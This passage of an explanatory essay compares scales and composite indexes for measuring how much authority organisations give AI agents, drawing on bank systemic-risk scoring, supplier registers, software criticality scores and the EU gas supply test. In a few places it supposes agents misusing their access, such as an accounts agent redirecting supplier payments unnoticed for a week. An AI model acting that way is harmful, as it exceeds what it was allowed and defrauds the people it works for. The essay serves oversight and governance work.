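Two scales from 2026 describe what an organisation allows an agent to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents Allowed Autonomy Levels, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL) as part of a method for planning deployments.

| Allowed Autonomy Levels | RAIL |
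|---|---|
| A1: carries out a single task when a person calls on it | 0: finds and summarises information |
| A2: gives advice, and people take any action | 1: recommends, and a person decides and acts |
| A3: carries out workflows under supervision | 2: acts, with approval for each consequential action |
| A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits, without step-by-step supervision | 3: takes a defined class of actions without individual approval |
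| A5: runs operations under policies set in advance | 4: coordinates broader tasks under general supervision |

ExxonMobil's reviewers first rate the system's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow. They then consider the risk, including whether people could reverse the agent's actions, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

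One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of A4, but the reviewers allow only A3 because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because a mistake is hard to undo once the wrong equipment is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues say that A2 would also be a reasonable level for the data-repair system. An allowed level therefore records a decision about the system, and another company could decide differently without being wrong.

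A3 also covers agents with very different amounts of supervision. It requires that a person approve an action, that the action be reversible, or that other safeguards limit the damage. One A3 agent might wait for approval before every action, while another makes thousands of reversible changes a day without approval. Under A3, reversibility can substitute for prior approval, whereas an index can report the two separately.

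RAIL separates an agent's autonomy level from the detailed limits on what it may do. An "operating envelope" lists the accounts, data and tools the agent may use, whom it may deal with, how much it may spend, how long its permission lasts, and when it must call in a person. The RAIL number only summarises how independently the agent may act within that envelope. Cuneo and colleagues state that the number does not measure risk, despite the name.

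Level numbers aren't comparable between scales. An agent that plans its own work but needs approval for every consequential action is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, A3 on ExxonMobil's, and 2 on the RAIL scale. A law that referred to "level 4 agents" without naming a scale could cover agents that need approval or agents that don't.

### Two agents at the same level

Suppose one agent sorts a company's photographs into folders and another pays the company's suppliers. Both are at level 5 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, because nobody approves what they do and the only control is an off switch. But someone can move misfiled photographs back, while money paid by mistake may be impossible to recover.

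An index can separate the photo sorter from the earlier payments agent. On the invented scores used earlier for access, irreversibility, resources and unsupervised rate, the photo sorter might score 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.30. The payments agent, with all review removed, would score 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.68.

The newer scales do better than the user roles here because they partly account for consequences. The photo sorter could qualify for A3, since its changes are reversible, while the payments agent would need A4. The sorter would probably be at the bottom of the RAIL scale, which concerns consequential actions outside the system, and the payments agent at 3.

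But these scales don't distinguish between two payments agents with different limits. An agent that may spend $50 a day and one that may spend $5 million a day can both be at A4 and RAIL 3. The level also stays the same if an agent makes 10,000 payments instead of ten, or pays strangers as well as known suppliers. AI-GRACE records these differences in the operating envelope, so anyone who sees only the level misses them.

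Conversely, an index can hide differences in human oversight that autonomy levels would show. The document indexer and the original payments agent both averaged 0.50, although nobody checks the indexer's work and a clerk reviews most of the agent's payments.

### One agent with several levels

An agent's level can also depend on what it is doing. Cuneo and colleagues describe a fictional banking assistant that reads a client's accounts and explains bills without asking, but needs the client's approval for each payment. They set conditions for each action and summarise the service as RAIL 2.

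Reporting the highest level works in this case because RAIL doesn't count routine reading. It would be misleading on the user-role scale. If that scale were applied to each action separately, reading would be at level 5, since the client isn't involved, and paying would be at level 4, so the highest level would describe the assistant's least dangerous work.

If the bank later let the assistant invest within set limits, investing could be at RAIL 3 while bill payments stayed at 2. The bank would also need a rule that investments can't use money reserved for an approved bill. Neither level includes that rule, because it concerns how the two permissions combine.

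### What levels do better

Anyone can understand a rule that an agent must not send money without a person's approval. A tester can check it by asking the agent to make an unapproved payment and seeing whether the money moves. Cuneo and colleagues add a harder test, in which someone changes the payee after the client has approved the payment. The bank's systems must reject the changed payment, because the approval covers one payee, amount, currency and date.

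A rule based on an index is easier to get around than one based on autonomy levels. Suppose a regulator forbids any payments agent from scoring above 0.65. The agent that pays without review scores 0.68, but its owner could comply by cutting its access score from 0.2 to 0.1 and still let it pay without review.

A rule based on autonomy levels can fail if people approve requests without reading them. An index that included the unsupervised rate would have the same problem, and people could also dispute its weights. Levels therefore seem better for writing rules, while an index seems better for noticing that the agents within one level have become more powerful.

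### Profiles between a level and an index

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a middle course. They grade an agent's autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality, and report the four grades together as an "agentic profile". The photo sorter and the payments agent would get the same autonomy grade but should differ in efficacy.

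A profile is more informative than a level and avoids the weights that an index needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each dimension raises its own questions for governance, which is a good reason to report them separately. For example, a regulator might require supervision because of an agent's autonomy and wider testing because of its generality.

However, two of the four dimensions, goal complexity and generality, are wrong for measuring authority because they mostly describe what kind of work an agent can do. A simple agent that only pays invoices would get low grades for both, even if it could empty the company's bank account. Profiles also leave many pairs of agents unranked, as Shajari's did, so an auditor would still have to decide which dimension matters most.

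### The Defense Science Board's objection

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the US military's advisers. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of autonomy levels funded by the Defense Department, called the levels "counter-productive", and recommended that the department stop using them.

The Board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator. Levels also imply that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, when it may operate at several at once because a person controls some functions and the computer controls others. The department had treated the levels as successive steps in development, which produced machines with particular automatic functions but not systems that coped well with surprises.

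As a replacement, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers ask three questions about each design. The first is which decisions belong to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is how that division changes during the mission, and the third is what trade-offs the design makes, such as giving up thoroughness for efficiency. The framework had some influence, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented it as part of the background to the department's research plans.

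Others have objected to the terminology. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, complained that different writers' levels rarely agree. For example, RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* reserves level 5 for drones that can handle any situation without a human, and says none exist yet. Feng and colleagues, in 2025, named existing agents at their own level 5, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, argues that autonomy has no levels at all, because a system either has supervision or doesn't. That may be a fair point about the word, but a company still has to distinguish a clerk who approves each payment from one who reads the log once a week.

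The newer scales answer some of the Board's objections, although the papers that propose them don't cite its report. Feng and colleagues define levels by what the user does, so the human's role is part of the definition. AI-GRACE allows different conditions for different actions. Zheng and colleagues defend levels mainly as practical, because lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply them, and people may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. They also define levels by who decides and acts, so that the definitions won't become outdated with each new model.

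This defence is reasonable, partly because the Board asked whether levels help engineers design a system, whereas ExxonMobil uses them to decide what a finished system may do. But neither paper shows that reviewers would agree on a level. ExxonMobil's team leaves the consistency of its ratings to future work, and nobody has yet tested AI-GRACE on a real deployment. The levels may also be turning back into a ladder, since ExxonMobil expects to move some systems up a level as confidence in them grows.

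### An earlier attempt at a combined score

The closest precedent for a composite index came from robotics. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops with the military and its contractors on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the results of the first 17 workshops.

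ALFUS rates a robot on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. It uses all three because independence alone would make a washing machine highly autonomous, since it needs no help during a wash. Each rating is a weighted average of more specific measures. One measure of independence is the share of time a person spends interacting with the robot, which falls from 66–95% near the bottom of the scale to 6–35% near the top.

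Huang and colleagues did not adopt an average of the three ratings as a single index. They say such an index would probably be over-simplified, and their diagram shows it greyed out. They point out that ratings of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8, and leave open whether that total means anything.

An appendix tries out a combined score anyway, compressing each of the three ratings to a scale from 0 to 3 and adding them. A bomb-disposal robot on a very complex mission in very difficult surroundings could get 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 out of 9, even if an operator steered it the whole time. A robot with moderate ratings on all three would also get 6. Because high ratings fully compensate for low ones, a robot with no independence can get a respectable score for autonomy.

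The weights were unfinished as well. The group had no guidelines for choosing them, so for the time being it allowed only 0 (irrelevant) and 1. An example of the planned software nevertheless gives two measures weights of 1 and 1.2 and scores of 6 and 8:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2)/2 = 7.8.

A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With the group's formula, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11. One of the open questions Huang and colleagues list is whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

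ALFUS lasted longer as a vocabulary than as a way to measure autonomy. According to NIST's catalogue entry for Huang (2004), *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, the ALFUS group later formed a subcommittee of SAE's committee on unmanned systems. But RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model of how tests could be combined, and one whose drawbacks prevent people from applying it directly.

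Donald and colleagues eventually calculated a single score from the three ALFUS dimensions for seven small drones. Their software turns measurements such as light levels and crashes into grades, then combines the grades using rules written in words. For example, a moderately complex mission in a highly complex environment counts as "good". But because they lacked data, they gave every drone the lowest rating for human independence, as if a pilot had controlled it throughout. The resulting "autonomy" scores therefore compare how well the drones performed, not how much help they needed.

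Missing tests distorted the ranking further. A drone's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on the tests it took, and some drones weren't available for all six. Drone F came first with 0.95 after taking only the take-off and landing tests. Drone A beat it on both but scored 0.85 overall, because it took all six tests and the endurance and room-clearing tests lowered its average. Similarly, if a company left unmeasured components out of an authority index, the agents it knew least about could look the safest.

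## How banks, suppliers and software are scored as critical dependencies

Financial regulators mostly avoid the problem of missing data because the largest banks must report every component of their scores. These scores identify critical dependencies (suppliers, institutions or components whose failure would seriously harm those who rely on them) and don't measure authority. But the bank score is a composite index that has been in use for over a decade and has legal consequences, and no score for AI agents has a comparable record of use or legal force.

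### The score for the largest banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores banks by how much damage their failure would do to the world economy, and deliberately leaves out how likely they are to fail. An authority index similarly scores what an agent is in a position to do, not how likely the agent is to misbehave.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives five categories a weight of 20% each:

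| Category | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, which are roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside its home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and securities it has issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody (safekeeping of clients' securities), underwriting and trading volume |
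| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

These make 13 indicators. For each one, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

*indicator score* = 10,000 × *bank's amount*/*sample total*.

A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator gets 300 points on that indicator. The Basel Committee averages the indicators within each category, counting underwriting and trading volume each half as much as payments or custody, and then averages the five categories.

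An earlier edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, from 2019, works through an invented bank. It handles 5% of the sample's payments, 20% of its custody and 0.1% of its underwriting, which gives indicator scores of 500, 2,000 and 10. (Trading volume was not yet an indicator.) Their average is 836.7, but the Committee caps substitutability at 500:

| Category | Without the cap | With the cap |
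|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Interconnectedness | 208.3 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 836.7 | 500 |
| Complexity | 391.7 | 391.7 |
| Overall score | 350 | 283 |

The Committee added the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. Once a bank reaches the cap, though, further growth in these services doesn't raise its substitutability score. If the invented bank doubled its share of custody to 40%, its overall score would still be 283, although the world would depend on it far more.

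The score determines how much extra capital a bank must have. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. The thresholds come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the number of banks in each group from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list:

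| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Without the cap, the invented bank would score 350, which would put it one group higher and raise its capital requirement by half a percentage point. On the real list, published by the Financial Stability Board on 25 November 2026, BNP Paribas moved up a group and Japan's MUFG moved down one. The Board said the complexity indicators contributed most to the changes in scores.

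Supervisors can override the calculated score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower requirement than a higher one, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a higher one. A regulator of AI could copy this rule by requiring a higher standard of proof from a company that wants a lower authority score for its own agent.

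Shares of a total are much less suitable for tracking authority over time. The sample's total exposures grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, from €66 trillion to €112 trillion. A bank whose exposures grew at the same rate would have had the same size score at both dates. Shares, like ranks, would not show a doubling of every agent's spending limit. The Basel Committee publishes the totals along with the scores, and an authority index that used shares would have to do the same.

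### Banks that shrink at year end

Most of the indicators measure a bank only on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting some of its business in December and restoring it in January, a practice known as window-dressing.

Derivatives make up one-fifteenth of the overall score, so one point of the score corresponds to 15 points on the derivatives indicator, or 0.15% of the sample total. At the end of 2024, that 0.15% was about €1.07 trillion. Cutting that much in a few weeks is more feasible than it sounds, because it is a notional amount, the figure used to calculate the payments on a contract, and the money at risk is far smaller. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets that stayed just below a threshold would need €2.5 billion less capital.

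Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether the score causes this behaviour. They had confidential quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. For each bank, they compared the fourth quarter (*Q4*) with the quarters on either side:

*window-dressing* = 100 × [(*Q3* − *Q4*) + (*Q1* − *Q4*)]/[(*Q3* + *Q1*)/2].

A bank whose derivatives fall from 100 to 90 and then return to 100 gets a value of 20, because the formula counts both the drop and the recovery.

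A dip in December could have other causes, since markets are quiet over Christmas and other rules also use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared banks close to a threshold, which had the most to gain, with banks farther away. The two groups behaved similarly until the capital requirements began to take effect in 2016, after which the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year end. They attribute about €30 trillion of the annual reduction to the score, which is around half of the year-end dip and about 5% of world activity. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a summary published a few months later, gives a range of 3% to 5%.

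The evidence on derivatives is good, because a holiday lull should affect both groups of banks being compared. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, pointed in the same direction but were less robust. Banks that expected to end up just below a threshold reduced their derivatives most. Those that expected to end up just above a threshold reduced theirs less, possibly because they expected supervisors to use their judgement to put them back in the higher group.

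The distortion appears to have lowered some banks' capital requirements. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate, based on EU banks, that up to 13 had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 than their figures from neighbouring quarters would have implied, and that three of these avoided the list. The distortion also raises the scores of banks that haven't changed their figures, because each score is a share of a total, which shrinks when another bank reduces its own figures.

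In March 2024, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the whole year, preferably of daily values, from January 2027. A joint reply from GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, and two other industry bodies referred to "perceived" window-dressing. That November, the Basel Committee (2024) said it had discussed the comments and would continue the work in 2025. Most recently, in March 2026, the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress* (2026) announced a review of the score's governance and transparency and promised an update later in the year. The Committee doesn't appear to have adopted the averages, although the proposed start date is only weeks away.

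Companies could window-dress an authority score much more easily than banks can window-dress theirs. To lower its score, a bank has to unwind contracts with other firms, while an administrator can remove an agent's permissions before an audit and restore them the next morning. Averaging over the year would only partly solve this. If an agent may spend $5,000 a day for 364 days and $5 million on the remaining one, its average daily limit is about $18,700, even though it could have lost $5 million in one day. For authority, recording the highest value during the year would be safer.

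### Technology suppliers in the EU and Britain

Banks themselves depend on technology companies. In October 2025, a cloud outage affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The EU and Britain have begun to supervise the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors collected these registers and then assessed the suppliers in two steps, first with indicators and thresholds and then with more room for judgement. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that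 they considered a supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily its customers could replace it, how concentrated their reliance on it was, and the range of services it provided.

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the 19 as large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

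Britain relies more on judgement. The criteria are set out in law, and the Treasury makes the designations (HM Treasury, 2024). Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Markets Media, *U.K. Financial Regulators to Oversee Critical Third Parties*, 2026). All four groups are also on the EU's list. A minister told Parliament to expect further designations as a rolling programme (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026), but the Treasury intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers (letter quoted in HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*).

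| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three European supervisors | The Treasury |
| Main basis | A prescribed two-step assessment | Judgement under criteria in law |
| First designations | 19, in November 2025 | 4, in July 2026 |
| Result | Direct oversight | Direct oversight |

No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is yet among the four that Britain has designated, and none appears to be on the EU's first list. Google and Microsoft develop AI, but they are designated as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. If a bank runs another company's model on a designated cloud, supervisors can examine whether the cloud is reliable, but they learn little from this about what the model does with the bank's accounts.

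That may change in Britain. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations and noted that the government may need to add specific AI firms as their use grows. In July, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks, which made it more important to put the regime into operation.

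The registers are the part of DORA most worth copying for AI agents, because they collect information from customers, who know what they use each supplier for. An AI developer usually can't see which bank accounts its customers have connected to an agent, so that information has to come from the customers. A similar register could list every agent a company runs, the systems it can change, its spending limit and who reviews its actions. DORA's designations would be less useful for an index, because a supplier is either on the list or off it, and a company that became twice as important after its designation would look the same as before.

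### Software that other software relies on

Much of the world's software includes free components that volunteers maintain. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a Criticality Score to find the ones that most need help with security. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* rates each project from 0 to 1 with a formula by the programmer Rob Pike, which the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* also uses:

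*C* = (1/Σ*α*<sub>i</sub>) · Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> · log(1 + *S*<sub>i</sub>)/log(1 + max(*S*<sub>i</sub>, *T*<sub>i</sub>)).

*S*<sub>i</sub> is the project's value on one parameter, such as its age in months, *α*<sub>i</sub> is that parameter's weight, and *T*<sub>i</sub> is the threshold at which the fraction reaches its maximum of 1. The threshold for age is 120 months, so a project that is ten or more years old gets 1. A five-year-old project gets log(61)/log(121) = 0.86, because the logarithm shrinks differences between high values.

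By default, the number of contributors and the number of mentions by other projects, a proxy for how many projects depend on the one being scored, have the highest weight, at 2 each. Age, the number of organisations involved, the frequency of commits (saved changes) and the frequency of comments each have a weight of 1. Recent releases and two counts of reported issues each have a weight of 0.5. The time since the last update has a weight of −1, so a project loses points if nobody has changed it recently.

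Most of these parameters reflect how busy and well known a project is, which has led to the criticism that the score measures popularity. The two heaviest parameters are enough to show the problem. Their thresholds are 5,000 contributors and 500,000 dependent projects. Suppose two people maintain a small library that 500,000 projects use, while 5,000 people contribute to a fashionable program that only 5,000 projects use:

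| | Contributors | Dependents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small library | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Fashionable program | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The fashionable program ranks above the library even though it has a hundredth as many dependents. Having only two maintainers lowers the library's score, although it makes the library more fragile, since either could fall ill or lose interest. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledged that many users rely on niche projects with far fewer users than the famous ones.

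The score's stated aim includes a project's "influence and importance", and a busy project with thousands of contributors is usually influential. Anyone can also calculate the score from public data, but public data can mislead in ways the final number doesn't show. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *The mismeasure of open source* that a project with no issues on GitHub may have no users, or may track its bugs somewhere else. Almost every criticality model Nesbitt has seen enters a zero in such cases or drops the project, when the right entry would be "unknown". Nesbitt considers the filters that decide which projects get a score to be a harsher version of the same failure.

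An index of AI authority based on public data would be open to both criticisms. Scoring by downloads and users would put a popular chatbot far above a payments agent that one bank built for itself. And if the bank published nothing about the agent's permissions, a carelessly built index would record its access as zero.

### The gas supply test

The EU's rule for gas supply dispenses with weights altogether and asks what would happen if something important broke. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017), countries calculate whether they could meet demand on an extremely cold day if they lost their largest piece of gas infrastructure. Zaccarelli (2018) gives the formula, known as N − 1:

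*N* − 1 = 100% × (*EP* + *P* + *S* + *LNG* − *I*)/*D*.

The first four terms are the maximum daily gas supply from border pipelines (*EP*), domestic production (*P*), storage (*S*) and terminals for liquefied gas shipped by sea (*LNG*). *I* is the capacity of the largest single facility, and *D* is demand on the kind of cold day that occurs about once in twenty years. A country needs a result of at least 100%.

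Suppose a country's two pipelines can deliver 35 and 25 million cubic metres a day, its wells 10, its two storage sites 15 each, and its terminal 20. That adds up to 120 million, against peak demand of 90 million. With everything working, the country has a third more than it needs. Without the larger pipeline, it has

100% × (120 − 35)/90 = 94%,

so it fails. If it had three pipelines of 20 million each, the total would still be 120 million, but the largest loss would be 20 million and the result would be 111%. No index based on total capacity could tell these two countries apart.

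The result is also easy to act on. A country at 94% needs another 5 million cubic metres a day, or an equivalent cut in peak demand. By contrast, a bank can't tell from a score of 283 alone what would happen to its customers if it failed.

The test removes only one facility and counts pipelines by their capacity, whether or not anyone sends gas through them. A country with three pipelines from the same exporter could therefore pass and still run short if the exporter stopped selling. A company that uses AI agents can make the same mistake if it tests the loss of only one agent at a time. Suppose it must process 1,000 invoices on its busiest day, and one agent can handle 600, a second 500, and its clerks 200. Without the first agent, the company could still process 700 invoices, or 70% of the total. But if both agents run on the same model and the model's developer has an outage, the clerks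 could process only 20%. The company should therefore also test the loss of whatever its agents have in common.

### Why dependence differs from authority

The invoice calculation shows how much the company depends on its agents, but it would give the same answer if the agents could only draft payments for the clerks to send. Dependence concerns the harm that follows when a service stops. Authority concerns what the service can do while it is running. The two can vary separately:

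| | Little authority | Much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Little dependence | A tool that sorts old photographs | A new trading agent in a firm whose traders could take over tomorrow |
| Much dependence | A read-only checker of drug interactions that a hospital can no longer do without | The accounts agent after most of the clerks have left |

The drug checker would score high on any of the measures of critical dependency, although it can't prescribe anything. The trading agent would score very low, even if it could lose millions in a morning. A regulator that chose which AI systems to supervise by their market share or the number of firms that use them would supervise the drug checker but not the trading agent.

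The Basel Committee gives substitutability a fifth of the weight when it scores banks, so a bank scores higher if its customers would struggle to replace it. That makes sense if the concern is that the bank will fail. But if ten vendors sell equally good payments agents, each agent is easy to replace, and the one a customer has installed can still empty that customer's account. An authority index should therefore leave substitutability out.

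The two kinds of failure also differ in how soon people notice them. Customers usually know within minutes that a cloud service has stopped, but an agent's misuse of its access may go unnoticed for weeks while everything appears to work normally, as in the Australian intrusion.

Dependence still matters when limiting an agent's authority, because the more people depend on the agent, the more disruption they face when its permissions are taken away. A regulator would probably want to see both the authority and dependence scores, since an agent that scores high on both is dangerous to leave running but also disruptive to stop.

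The gas test can be adapted to authority by changing what fails. Instead of removing the largest facility, a company could assume that the agent with the most authority misuses it until somebody notices. An illustrative version for money would be

*cover* = 100% × (*B* − *X*)/*D*,

where *B* is the company's cash, *X* is the most that any one agent could lose before somebody stopped it, and *D* is what the company has to pay this month. The accounts agent from earlier could redirect the $600,000 that staff pay to suppliers by hand each week. If the company had $2 million in the bank, owed $1.6 million, and noticed the theft after a week, it would still owe the suppliers their money, and its cover would be

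100% × (2 − 0.6)/1.6 = 87.5%.

It could reach 100% by limiting the loss to $400,000, for example by having a clerk confirm changes to bank details for the largest suppliers. This test needs no weights and produces a threshold that means something to the company. Like the exposure formula, it ignores harm that has no price and depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. If several agents share a model with the same flaw, the company would have to add up the possible losses from all of them.

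### Data that someone has to report

The formula for scoring banks would be of little use if the law didn't make them supply the data. Any bank with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators every year. The Basel Committee's instructions for the latest exercise run to 59 pages and are meant to make two banks with the same business report the same figures. Supervisors review the data each summer before they calculate the scores. When a bank corrects a mistake, every bank's score changes slightly because the totals include the corrected figures.

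Nothing comparable exists for the permissions of AI agents. A company could report them voluntarily, but it would have to decide what counts as one system, one action or one agent. The companies with the most to hide would also be the least likely to take part. A financial regulator could start with the firms that already keep registers for DORA, since they have staff and procedures for this kind of reporting. Agents' spending limits would be the easiest component to require, because a bank can check them against its own payment settings.

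The reporting rules would also need to specify whose authority to add together. The Basel Committee scores a banking group as a whole, so a bank can't lower its score by dividing itself into subsidiaries. Without a similar rule, a company could replace one agent that may spend $5 million a day with a hundred that may each spend $50,000 a day. Each agent's authority would look modest, although the company's total would be unchanged.

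## From individual agents to a figure tracked for the whole economy

A regulator that wanted a single figure for a whole economy would also have to combine the scores of many agents. Suppose an economy has 100 payments agents that each score 0.6 on an index from 0 to 1, and companies then install 900 photo sorters that each score 0.1. The sum of the scores rises from 60 to 150 and the average falls from 0.6 to 0.15, even though the agents that can move money are the same as before.

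The sum also treats six photo sorters as equal to one payments agent, which is hard to defend. A regulator could instead count the agents that score above, say, 0.8. Harmless agents wouldn't affect that count, but the count would depend on very few cases. If only ten agents in the country should score above 0.8 and a bank mistakenly scores two of them at 0.79, the national figure falls by a fifth.

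Adding works better for amounts in natural units, such as the dollars that agents can spend in a day without review, than for index scores. Agents that only sort photos add nothing to that total, however many there are. Publishing a few such totals alongside the number of very powerful agents would probably be more useful than publishing any sum or average of index scores.

### Agents that direct other agents

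Even a total in dollars can count the same money twice when one agent delegates to others, unless each budget is listed once, where it originates. Permissions are harder to trace to an origin. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, get round this by starting from outcomes instead of agents. They list 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. For each one, they find the groups of participants (people, agents or AI reviewers) that could bring it about and that would fail without any one of their members. A participant's score is

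*a* = (1/599) · Σ 1/*d*,

where *d* is the size of the smallest such group that includes the participant. Outcomes it can't help with add zero. When OpenAI's Codex is set to ask for approval, its main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

If that agent starts ten copies of itself, each copy also scores 0.764. The eleven scores add up to 8.4, although the group can bring about only the same 597 outcomes. The copies still matter because they do more work and any of them can go wrong, but the rate of unsupervised action already accounts for that.

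A regulator should therefore score such a group once. The World Economic Forum has a similar rule for its authorisation records. Duet writes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that several agents that work together count as one system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an organisation may need to limit which permissions an agent can pass on. A record of those limits would show how far authority could spread from one agent.

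### Many agents on one model

Agents that share a model may fail together even if they work for unrelated companies. Suppose *n* agents each have yearly losses with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two agents' losses is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the total is

*σ*·√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 agents and a *σ* of $1 million each, the combined risk is $10 million if the agents fail independently and $100 million if they always fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation near one for agents on the same model, so a bank should add their risks in full. That correlation seems too high for everyday mistakes, since the agents do different work with different tools, but it is more plausible for an outage or a flaw in the model itself.

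A regulator could allow for this by adding up authority for each model. With invented figures:

| Model | Spending possible without review, per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | 50% |
| B | $30 million | 30% |
| C | $20 million | 20% |

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the companies' shares. Here that gives

*H* = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

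*H* would be 0.33 if the three models had equal shares and 1 if one model had everything. Because it uses shares, as the bank scores do, it wouldn't show overall growth, so the regulator would also need to publish the $50 million that depends on model A. The real market is also concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80%, although this measures sales rather than authority.

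*H* also assumes that different models fail independently, but there is evidence against that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions had many failures in common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It leaves open whether this holds outside finance.

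If the failures of different models have a correlation of *ρ*, the index becomes *H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*). With a *ρ* of 0.5, the three models above score 0.69, which is higher than the 0.66 for three independent models with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. Spreading agents across several providers may therefore help much less than *H* suggests. The regulator could estimate *ρ* by giving the same tasks to agents on different models and comparing their errors.

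### Who has the data

The information for these totals is scattered, and every source leaves something out:

| Source | What it could supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Tool calls, by model | Customers' spending limits, and models that companies run on their own machines |
| Public tool registries | Tools published and installed | Private tools, and the permissions users set |
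| Employers' permission records | Access, limits and required approvals | Agents nobody registered, and access nobody knew about |
| Incident reports | What went wrong | Agents that cause no incidents, and failures that companies keep to themselves |

Employers' records come closest to what an index needs. The World Economic Forum proposes a standard one, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, with seven sections:

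- the agent's identity and purpose
- the systems, data and people it works with
- what it may do, may do conditionally and may not do
- how the organisation enforces those limits
- the test results required before it gets more authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- who signed off, and when they must review the decision

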